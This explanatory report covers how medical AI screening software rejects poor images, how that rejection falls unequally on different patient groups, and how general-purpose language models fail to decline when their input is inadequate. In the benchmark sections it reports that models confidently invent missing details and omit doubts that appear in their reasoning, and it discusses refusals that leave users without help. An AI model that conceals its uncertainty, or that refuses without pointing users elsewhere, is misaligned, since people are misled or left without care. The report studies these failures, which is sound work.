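The report on IDx-DR's main trial includes a table comparing the 819 participants whose results Abràmoff and colleagues could analyse with the 73 whose results they could not. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar table for a later trial, which tested a new version of the software with a cheaper hand-held camera. Neither article gives the failure rate for each group, so the rates below are calculated from the counts in the two tables.

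| Group | Not analysable, 2018 report | Not analysable, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 6.3% (38/604) | 6.4% (31/488) |
| 65 and over | 12.2% (35/288) | 16.0% (21/131) |
| White | 6.1% (34/557) | 7.9% (33/418) |
| Black | 12.8% (34/265) | 11.7% (13/111) |
| Hispanic | 6.9% (10/144) | 5.5% (15/274) |
| Clouded lens, or lens not gradable | 29.2% (35/120) | Not given |
| Clear or artificial lens | 4.9% (38/772) | Not given |

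In the first trial, the rejection rate for Black participants was about twice the rate for White participants. Hispanic participants had about the same rate as White participants in both trials, so not every minority group was rejected more often.

Abràmoff and colleagues reported no significant difference by race in the first trial, but a standard chi-squared test on the Black and White counts alone gives a p-value of about 0.001. The published analysis may have used all nine racial categories in the table, several of which contain only a few people, which would make a difference between two of them harder to detect. However, choosing the two largest groups after seeing the counts makes a low p-value more likely, so the 0.001 result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove a difference. In the second trial, the researchers compared White participants with everyone else and found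 no significant difference (p = 0.44).

These rates also include people the software did not reject. Of the 73 participants in the first trial, 40 were unanalysable because they had no completed expert grade, and the software had rejected only the other 33. The table does not show how many of the 34 Black participants were in each group. The rates are not adjusted for age or cataract either. If the Black participants were older or had more cataracts, that could explain some or all of the gap.

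### Skin photographs

There is little evidence on whether skin tone affects rejection. *Remote Monitoring of Cryosurgery Response Using a Smartphone App*, a study of photographs that patients took after treatment, lists the lack of diverse skin types as a limitation and notes that imaging can vary with skin tone. DERM rejects some lesions that are especially relevant to people with dark skin, such as moles on the soles of the feet, because of their location rather than poor image quality.

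There is better evidence that the consequences of a poor skin photograph vary from place to place. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* describes a British trial in which people who had been treated for melanoma checked their own skin and sent photographs of anything worrying to a specialist nurse. About 63% of the submissions had some blurring. The nurse could make a decision from roughly four in ten submissions and asked for more photographs in most of the other cases.

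Many patients never sent the requested photographs. In Grampian, in Scotland, 23 of 56 requests went unanswered (41%), compared with 38 of 53 in Cambridge (72%). The reason is unclear, and the two groups may have differed in age, health or confidence with the app. The low response is worrying because all of these patients had already had a dangerous skin cancer and had noticed something that concerned them. Many of the requests might have been avoided if the app had warned patients before they sent the photograph.

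### Why the rates differ

**Clouded lenses.** Cataract has the strongest link with failure in the first IDx-DR trial, where the rate was six times as high for people with a clouded or ungradable lens. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a significant difference between analysable and unanalysable participants only in lens status. At the German hospital, the software rejected 61% of the 18 patients whose records mentioned a cataract obscuring the right retina.

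**Pupil size.** Hunfeld and colleagues measured the pupils of 141 patients. Only 32% of those with a pupil narrower than 3 mm got a result. Pupils averaged 4.3 mm in patients with a result, 3.5 mm in those the software rejected, and 2.7 mm in those from whom staff could not get a full set of images. Pupils tend to shrink with age, so some of the effect of age is an effect of pupil size, which drops can often correct.

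**Pigmentation.** A dark retina reflects less light back to the camera, which could produce dim photographs, but the evidence that this causes rejections is weak. *Evaluating the Feasibility of a Telescreening Program for Retinopathy of Prematurity* describes a Danish programme that photographs the retinas of premature babies. The photographer and the on-site ophthalmologist were both more likely to call the photographs unsatisfactory if the retina was darker. An ophthalmologist who read the same images elsewhere showed no such trend. Each ophthalmologist was dissatisfied with three sessions or fewer, so any of these trends could rest on one or two babies.

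Pigmentation also matters to camera designers. Stepanov, Thorstensen and Tschudi built a camera that lights the retina through the white of the eye, and tried different colours of light on ten people whose skin ranged from very pale to very dark (*Impact of illumination spectrum and eye pigmentation on image quality*, 2021). If pigmentation does make photographs dimmer, a better light source would help more than changing the software's threshold.

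Clinics in poor areas are more likely to need cheap, portable equipment. According to *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of 700 people in Sri Lanka found that 43.4% of images from a hand-held camera were ungradable without pupil-dilating drops and 12.8% with them. In a smaller comparison in which everyone had drops, 8% to 12% of images from a hand-held camera were ungradable, compared with 5% to 7% from a table-top camera, so the camera matters, but less than the drops. In the 2024 trial of IDx-DR, 95.8% of participants got a result, compared with 96.1% in the original trial with a table-top camera, which suggests that software can adapt to a cheaper camera.

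Tran and colleagues mention that software trained on retinal images from a Chinese population had lower specificity for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. Those errors were false alarms, not rejections. But a quality classifier that learned what a good photograph looks like from one population could similarly reject good photographs from another.

Most of these causes can affect the same patient. A 75-year-old at an underfunded clinic may have a cataract and small pupils and be photographed with a cheap camera. If researchers compare rejection rates by ethnicity or deprivation alone, they will attribute the combined effect to whichever characteristic they recorded.

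### What unequal rejection costs

Software can be equally accurate for two groups and still miss more disease in one of them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each attend screening, and 10% of each group have the disease. The software has a sensitivity of 90% in both groups, but it rejects 12% of group A and 4% of group B. Half of the rejected patients go to the follow-up examination, which finds all the disease among them. For simplicity, assume that disease is as common among rejected patients as among everyone else, and that every patient the software flags gets a diagnosis.

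| Patients with the disease | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Given a result but missed by the software | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Rejected and never examined | 6 | 2 |
| Missed altogether | 14.8 | 11.6 |

Group A has 28% more missed cases, but a study that left out rejected patients would report a sensitivity of 90% for both groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity in the first IDx-DR trial, but their analysis could include only the 819 participants with results, so it can't rule out a difference in missed cases like the one in the example.

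The gap depends on how many rejected patients attend their appointments. If only 22% did, as in Pittsburgh, the software and the missed appointments together would leave 18.2 cases undetected in group A and 12.7 in group B. If everyone attended, group A would do slightly better than group B (8.8 undetected cases against 9.6), because more of its members would get an examination that is more accurate than the software. The groups would have the same number of undetected cases if attendance were 90%, which is equal to the software's sensitivity. Rejection makes a diseased patient less likely to be diagnosed whenever the patient is less likely to attend than the software would have been to detect the disease.

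Rejections also burden people without the disease. The software rejects images from 108 of them in group A and 36 in group B, and each has to choose between another appointment and not knowing whether their eyes are healthy.

### When abstention makes a group's results less accurate

In the example, the software is equally accurate for both groups on the images it reads. Abstention can also raise or lower accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied confidence-based abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which earlier work had found models relying on a misleading clue.

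One task was to recognise fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated.

Abstention may not help them, because the model can be confident as well as wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it reads X-rays of 900 typical patients and 100 patients with fluid but no tube:

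| | Typical patients | Fluid but no tube | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, answering every case | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Correct, answering only confident cases | 720 of 750 (96%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 740 of 800 (92.5%) |

Abstention raises accuracy overall but lowers it for patients without a tube. When the image shows no tube, the model often predicts with high confidence that there is no fluid, so abstention removes many of its correct low-confidence answers and leaves most of its high-confidence mistakes.

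Jones and colleagues describe this using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus that confidence when its answer is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Most of the remaining cases have large positive margins in a group the model handles well, but many have large negative margins in a group it handles badly. For symmetric margin distributions, the researchers proved that a group's accuracy when the model answers every case, together with a condition on the distribution's shape, determines whether accuracy steadily rises or steadily falls as the model abstains more.

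In the experiments, abstaining more often lowered the model's accuracy for the worst-off group when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. For chest X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved for every group, but unequally. With the model answering half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

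Chance alone might cause some widening, so the researchers also calculated the effect of spreading the same numbers of right and wrong answers across the groups at random. The worst-off groups did substantially worse with the real models than with this random allocation.

These results apply most directly to confidence-based abstention, such as decision referral in mammography. A check for blur or darkness doesn't depend on the disease model's confidence, so it may not have the same effect. The study also defined its groups by combining the correct answer with a misleading clue, not by ethnicity or income. Still, the findings show that a rise in overall accuracy after abstention is not evidence that every group has benefited.

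### Gains in access to screening

Unequal rejection has to be weighed against the number of people who would otherwise get no screening. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large US health system, began using IDx-DR at some of its primary care clinics in 2020. The share of diabetic patients who had their eyes tested during the year rose from 46.1% in 2019 to 54.5% in 2021 at those clinics and stayed at about 40% at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 percentage points at the clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5 at the clinics with the software.

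The clinics were not chosen at random, and the period includes the pandemic, so other causes may have contributed. Patients who did not speak English gained only 2.8 points. It's unclear whether patients counted as tested if the software rejected their photographs.

Even a pessimistic assumption leaves a gain, though. At the clinics that adopted the software, 45.5% of Black patients had a test in 2019 and about 57.7% in 2021. If the software had done all the 2021 tests and given no result in 12.8% of them, the rate for Black participants in the first IDx-DR trial, about 50.3% of Black patients would still have had a result, a gain of 4.8 points instead of 12.2.

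In the worked example, too, a fairly small improvement in access would outweigh the effect of rejection. Screening finds 85.2 of every 100 diseased patients who attend in group A and 88.4 in group B. If both groups had been attending at the same rate, only about 4% more people in group A would need to attend (52 instead of 50, for example) for screening to find as many cases as in group B.

Abràmoff and colleagues make a similar argument about clinics in their report on the cheaper camera. Clinics that serve poor, rural and minority patients have been slower to adopt the software, partly because the original camera is expensive and takes up space. The software's sensitivity was 81.5% with the hand-held camera, compared with 87.2% in the original trial. The researchers calculate that the cheaper system will still find more disease if it reaches at least 1.07 times as many patients. Some of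 them work for the companies that make the software and the camera, but the calculation is easy to check, since 87.2 divided by 81.5 is 1.07.

The access figures are a good reason to introduce the software in clinics where few patients get their eyes tested, but not to ignore the rejection gap, because a clinic can keep the gain in access and still reduce the number of patients who leave without a result.

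### Possible remedies

Better photography is the most obvious remedy. In a study of 3,650 English patients by Scanlon, Foy and colleagues (2005), 19.7% had ungradable images without pupil-dilating drops and 3.7% with them, although the photographers also took two pictures of each eye after the drops instead of one. However, *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* cites a study in which 9.4% of patients declined screening because of the wait and possible discomfort from drops. Using drops only after a failed attempt, as the IDx-DR trial did, limits this problem.

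Practice also reduces rejections. At the German hospital, the software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's patients on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break, it rejected 18.8%. Jennifer Lim, a retina specialist in Chicago, told The Hospitalist that the problem is "fixable" and that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training.

If better photography halved the rejection rates in the worked example, to 6% and 2%, missed cases would fall to 12.4 in group A and 10.8 in group B, and the gap would shrink from 3.2 cases to 1.6. Raising attendance from 50% to 80% without changing the rejection rates would do more, cutting missed cases to 11.2 and 10.4 and the gap to 0.8. Higher attendance would also help people with dense cataracts, for whom another photograph is unlikely to work. To raise attendance, a clinic could book the eye examination before the patient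 leaves, or phone those who do not attend.

Another option is a more lenient quality threshold for the group with more rejections. This would make the rejection rates equal, but it might not find more disease. Suppose the software starts to read the photographs of eight of the 12 diseased patients it had been rejecting in group A. Had they been rejected, half of those eight would have gone to a follow-up examination and been diagnosed. If the software finds the disease in only 30% of them because their photographs are poor, missed cases in group A rise from 14.8 to 16.4. The change helps only if the software's sensitivity on the extra images is higher than the follow-up rate.

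A threshold for each ethnic group would also require the clinic to record every patient's ethnicity and treat people differently because of it, even though a small pupil may be what makes the image ungradable. It makes more sense to address the cause, with drops for a small pupil and an eye examination for a cataract.

Jones and colleagues had more success improving confidence-based abstention through training than through thresholds. They used group DRO, which trains a model to do well on the group where it performs worst instead of on average. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstention improved the results for all of them. The method requires group labels for the training examples, but not for the patients the finished model is used on.

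These remedies are hard to evaluate without rejection rates for each group. The tables from the two IDx-DR trials would be much more useful if they separated patients whom the software rejected from those without an expert grade. Research that uses software to select images has the same gap. Injety and colleagues started with 67,279 UK Biobank participants and had good-quality images for 52,737. They published normal ranges for the blood vessels of each ethnic group, but the main text does not give the ethnicity of the 14,542 people who were excluded. If people with certain kinds of eyes are more likely to fail the quality check, the normal ranges may not fit them.

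Trials are usually too small to show whether rejection rates differ between groups. A trial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 4% and 8%. The first IDx-DR trial had 265 Black participants with complete procedures, and the second had 111. Clinics that use the software every day would reach 550 much sooner. Their records could provide each group's rejection rate, both on the first attempt and at the end of the visit, and the number of rejected patients who later had an eye examination.

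## Whether general-purpose models decline when the input is inadequate

General-purpose language and vision-language models often answer questions that nobody could answer from the information supplied. Most tests have no separate quality check like IDx-DR's, so the same model has to detect that something is missing and write the response.

### Questions with missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In its introductory example, a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. A good response would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it, and the researchers count either as abstention.

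Some questions lack necessary details. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave the user's intention unclear. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They also kept the complete versions to check that models still answered them.

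The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgments matched the human labels for 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference, with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstaining about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

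Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing details. Their reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

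Kirichenko and colleagues tested published versions of Tülu 3 from several stages of training to see where the problem arises. Recall on questions with missing details fell sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from example responses. The researchers suspect that few of the examples contained such questions. The last stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention more generally.

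Newer results suggest that users still get little warning when a model guesses what a question means. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to underspecified questions, which referred to something without identifying it. The answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of the 471 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. These figures exclude responses that asked for clarification, so they don't show how often models declined.

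### Missing, masked and degraded images

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) turns answerable questions about images into unanswerable ones by changing the evidence. It tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 examples. With an ordinary prompt, the models rarely abstained. They tended to abstain when the image or text was missing, but to answer when the evidence was degraded or contradictory. This is worrying for medical use, because quality checks are needed to catch inputs like blurred photographs, whereas missing files are easy to detect without AI.

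Models do not always decline when the image is absent, either. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions, once with the images and once without. On 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image.

Much of this could be luck. The figure was 86% on yes-or-no questions, where five models guessing at random would reach 97%, and 61% on multiple-choice questions, where they would reach 70%. The 17.5% for other open-ended questions is more informative because a lucky guess is much less likely. Some of those questions probably give away the answer in their wording or need only general knowledge. A correct answer about a picture is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture.

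GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, but it also returned nothing for 38% of the questions with images, perhaps because the test limited responses to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The empty responses are therefore not clear evidence of caution, and the researchers did not count them as abstentions. They are ambiguous in the same way as an X-ray on which detection software has left no marks.

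Models have also answered medical questions without the relevant evidence. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. When the researchers asked directly for a diagnosis, the model gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When they asked it to describe the image first, it abstained in 72%.

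That is a large gain from changing the prompt, but the model still failed to abstain on about 56 of the 200 images. The test also used only covered lesions, so it does not show whether the longer prompt makes the model decline more often when the lesion is visible.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models with the wrong image as well as with none. Its 1,852 questions, drawn from 1,499 patients, asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. The researchers measured how often models still answered when an unrelated image replaced the X-ray, and how often the answer flipped when the replacement was an X-ray with the opposite finding. They sorted the models into those that used the image, those that ignored it and those that behaved inconsistently. Accuracy alone can't separate these groups, because a model that ignores the image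 may still score well by favouring the more common answer.

A badly designed test can also make models look better at abstaining than they are. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for asking models whether a question is answerable, which prompts them to look for a problem. A patient who uploads a blurred photograph is unlikely to ask whether their question can be answered from it.

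The same study cites a benchmark whose designers made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the tables, without the questions, identified the unanswerable cases with more than 99% accuracy. A model could therefore score well by declining whenever a table had a blank cell, even if the question concerned a different part of the table. Whether a photograph is good enough also depends on the question being asked about it.

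### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes figures for the newest ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual knowledge, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company says the current version, from October 2026, has 3,000. The questions are meant to be complete and to have known answers, so the test measures whether models decline when they lack knowledge, not whether they notice inadequate input.

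The test's best-known result is its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial answer. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half the model's answers are false.

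Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra nevertheless has the second-highest accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), after Claude Fable 5.2. The table uses Fable's results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, as are Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy.

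| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 4% |

The last column is close to selective risk, the error rate among the cases a model answers, though it leaves out partly right answers. Fable gives fewer wrong answers than Opus but has a higher hallucination rate, because it answers so many questions correctly that few remain in that rate's denominator.

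The rate can even rise when a model improves. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable answers about 790 correctly and 120 wrongly, and declines or partly answers the other 90. If it answered ten of those 90 correctly, its rate would rise from 120/210 (57%) to 120/200 (60%) without any new mistakes. The company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the ten extra correct answers would slightly lower Fable's score.

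Nor is a low rate proof of a good model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%.

The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable scores 67 and Carbon 54. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more correct answers and about seven more wrong ones. Carbon would therefore be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

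Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models' net scores were only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 63%, so wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%.

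Those results come from the older question set, and rates from the two sets are not comparable. Argon scored 15% on the old set and 4% on the new one.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and testing reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing (0.1 points) than by declining (0 points). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

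Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's confidence that its answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. At 75% it loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at 90% it loses 9. A model with 80% confidence should therefore answer at the 75% threshold, where its expected score is 0.2, and decline at 90%, where its expected score would be −1. This is Chow's rule with a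 rejection cost of 1 − t.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers could ignore a few specialised tests of guessing and compete on the other benchmarks.

Besides scoring, Kalai and colleagues trace errors to the first phase of training, when models learn to imitate large amounts of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this phase. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but the usual scoring discourages that.

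### Objections to the scoring explanation

Guessing fell recently even though most benchmarks still gave no credit for declining. This could still fit Kalai and colleagues' account, because developers may have reduced guessing after a prominent leaderboard began to reward it. Artificial Analysis's leading index already included AA-Omniscience when GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came out, and the company says that fewer hallucinations helped Argon's index score. The published scores don't show whether this is why guessing fell. Artificial Analysis now also uses a version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit, with an option to decline.

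Human preferences, as well as benchmarks, may encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers often train models on human ratings, and that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained this way could keep guessing even if every benchmark stopped rewarding guesses.

The account also fits missing knowledge better than missing input. If every question in a benchmark has a correct answer, a penalty for mistakes encourages the model to decline difficult questions but gives it no practice at noticing that a dog's weight is missing. In the Tülu results, the loss of abstention in the last stage, which rewarded correct answers, supports Kalai and colleagues. But the sharp fall on questions with missing details came earlier, and a shortage of suitable examples seems to explain it better.

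Finally, penalties work only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% confident about a set of blurred images but right about only 60% of them. At the 90% threshold, it would answer every time and lose an average of 3 points per image. Training with these penalties might make it less confident about blurred images, but only if the training included enough of them.

### Ways to make models decline

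The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to instruct it to. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, describing when a model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without much loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were justified). But instructions can also fail completely. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

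Training on refusals uses examples that pair inadequate inputs with suitable responses. *Knowing When Not to Answer* concludes that, for images, models need this training more than they need better prompts. *From Knowing to Abstaining* adds that the examples should explain what evidence is missing, because the model learns little from the label "unanswerable" alone. An explanation would also be more useful to the user.

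*Dr. No* (2026) instead changes the model's internal activity while it is running. The paper looks for internal features associated with abstention and uses them to steer the model towards declining. It also tests whether features found with one set of questions work on others, including mathematics problems.

Both methods could make a model decline too often. To detect this, one of the benchmarks in *Dr. No* pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 solvable questions correctly and declines 60 of their unsolvable partners. It succeeds on between 50 and 60 pairs. If further training makes it decline 90 of the unsolvable questions but answer only 55 of the solvable ones correctly, it can succeed on at most 55 pairs, even though a test containing only unsolvable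 questions would show a large improvement.

Developers can use confidence estimates to withhold answers that fall below a threshold. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, even simple methods of this kind did better than ordinary prompting. Hedging in the model's wording is a poor substitute for these estimates. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. These and the study's other figures imply that discarding every hedged answer would remove about 17% of answers, more than a third of them correct, and lower the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

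**Separate checkers** split the work between several models so that one can check another's answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested two such arrangements, and both abstained more often than a single model but were somewhat less accurate. Passing the question through a fixed sequence of models worked at least as well as letting them go back and forth. The paper interprets this as a sign that the main problem is how poorly models judge their own confidence, which more rounds of reasoning do not fix.

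## Which features of clinical rejection can be built into general-purpose models

Suppose someone sends a general-purpose chatbot a dimly lit photograph of a mole and asks whether the mole is safe. The photograph shows only a brown smudge, which could be a harmless mole or an early melanoma, so it supports neither "yes" nor "no".

Each part of retinal screening's routine for unreadable images has a possible counterpart in a chatbot. Researchers and companies have proposed or built some of these counterparts, and the rest are extrapolations from the clinic. A table after the last feature shows which are which.

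### A check on the photograph before the answer

A chatbot could use a small classifier, like IDx-DR's quality check, to examine a photograph before the main model replies. Google's DermAssist already has such a classifier for skin photographs.

DermAssist can judge image quality more easily than a chatbot could, because its users have come to ask about a skin, hair or nail problem. A chatbot would have to identify the user's question and choose a standard of image quality for it before checking the photograph. The dim photograph would be good enough, for example, if the user wanted to know which shoulder the mole was on.

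ChatGPT has already done something like the first step. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that, in 2025, sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. A router could similarly send questions about moles to a classifier for skin photographs.

But nobody can write a standard for every question. A developer might write them for photos of moles, X-rays, medicine labels and a few dozen other inputs where a misreading could hurt someone. For everything else, the main model would still have to judge whether its input is good enough, and models tend to answer even when the evidence is degraded.

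The check should also examine the original file, because a chatbot with image-editing tools could brighten the picture to get it accepted, as some of the Thai nurses did.

### A reason that helps the user

For the mole, a useful reply would be that the photograph is too dark to show the edge and colours, with a request for another taken in daylight. IDx-DR's operators and patients using TrueImage already get this kind of feedback.

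A chatbot can have other reasons for withholding a verdict, and they call for different replies:

| Why there is no verdict | Would a better photograph help? | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph is too dark | Yes | How to retake it |
| The photograph is sharp but the mole is ambiguous | No | Have a doctor examine it |
| The developer restricts medical advice | No | The chatbot doesn't give diagnoses, but a doctor can |

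The last row describes a real possibility. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its early 2025 version included a rule on regulated advice, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

It is harder to know whether the stated reason is true. IDx-DR's message comes from the detectors that caused the rejection, but a chatbot writes its explanation as part of the reply, and that explanation may have little to do with what made it decline. Researchers could test this by replacing the dim photograph with a well-lit one of the same mole. If the chatbot still declines but gives a different reason, the darkness was probably not why it declined the first time.

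### A limit on retries

The IDx-DR trial allowed six attempts, the last three with eye drops. A limit saves time, and it also reduces the chance that an unreadable photograph eventually slips through. Suppose a quality check wrongly accepts 10% of unreadable photographs and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass is 27% over three attempts and 47% over six. Real attempts are not independent, because photographs taken under the same bedroom lamp will look much the same. But luck does matter, and one person's photographs passed IDx-DR's check only five times out of ten.

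A chatbot could stop asking for photographs of the mole after, say, three failures and advise an examination instead. The limit would apply only to the verdict on the mole, and the user could still ask about anything else. Changing something between attempts would also make sense, as with the eye drops. For instance, somebody else could hold the phone.

A clinic can enforce its limit much more easily than a chatbot. A chatbot's user can start a new conversation, try another company's model or reword the question. If the chatbot declines each wording 90% of the time, a user who tries ten wordings has about a 65% chance of getting a verdict, assuming the responses are independent.

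The user may also insist on an answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, and that context alone can override the weakest ones, called guidelines. In the early 2025 version, asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty were guidelines. So "I know it's dark, just give me your best guess" might be a legitimate instruction, and a model would have no reason to resist it if the photograph were of a bird.

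The chatbot can also give an honest best guess about the mole. It can explain that most moles are harmless and that this photograph adds no information, so the user gets the guess and knows what it is based on.

### Somewhere to send the user

When a clinic rejects a patient's image, it can refer the patient to an eye specialist. Chatbot developers already accept the principle of referral for emergencies. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to point people in distress to crisis resources where appropriate. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A question about a mole is less urgent, but the user still needs to know whom to ask.

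An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot dim photographs of moles, and ten of the moles are melanomas. The chatbot recognises half of the melanomas from dim photographs and 90% from good ones, and 70% of users can take a good photograph when asked. Everyone it warns sees a doctor, but only 22% of those who get no verdict do, as in Pittsburgh. The table shows what happens to the ten people with melanoma.

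| The chatbot's reply | See a doctor | Told the mole is safe | No verdict and no doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict from the dim photograph | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "I can't tell", and nothing more | 2.2 | 0 | 7.8 |
| A request for a better photograph, then advice to see a doctor | 7.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Fewer than half as many people with melanoma see a doctor after a bare refusal as after an unreliable verdict. The numbers would be equal only if half of the people who got no verdict saw one. The unreliable verdict still isn't a good idea, because it would give five people a reason to ignore a mole that later changed. It would also frighten some of the 990 people without melanoma, whom the table leaves out. Most of the benefit of declining to give a verdict comes from what happens after the refusal.

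A chatbot that refers a user to a specialist usually can't book the appointment or find out whether the user went. Many users have no dermatologist within reach, and for some questions no specialist exists. Referral takes little effort from the developer, and the burden falls on the user and the doctor. If a chatbot sent everyone with a mole to a clinic, those users could crowd out the patients who most needed to be there.

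### Warnings without reassurance

The English rule for poor retinal images allows a referral but not an all-clear. A chatbot could apply the same rule to a badly lit photo of a mole. If the outline looks ragged despite the poor light, the chatbot should say so and advise an examination. If nothing looks wrong, it should not call the mole safe.

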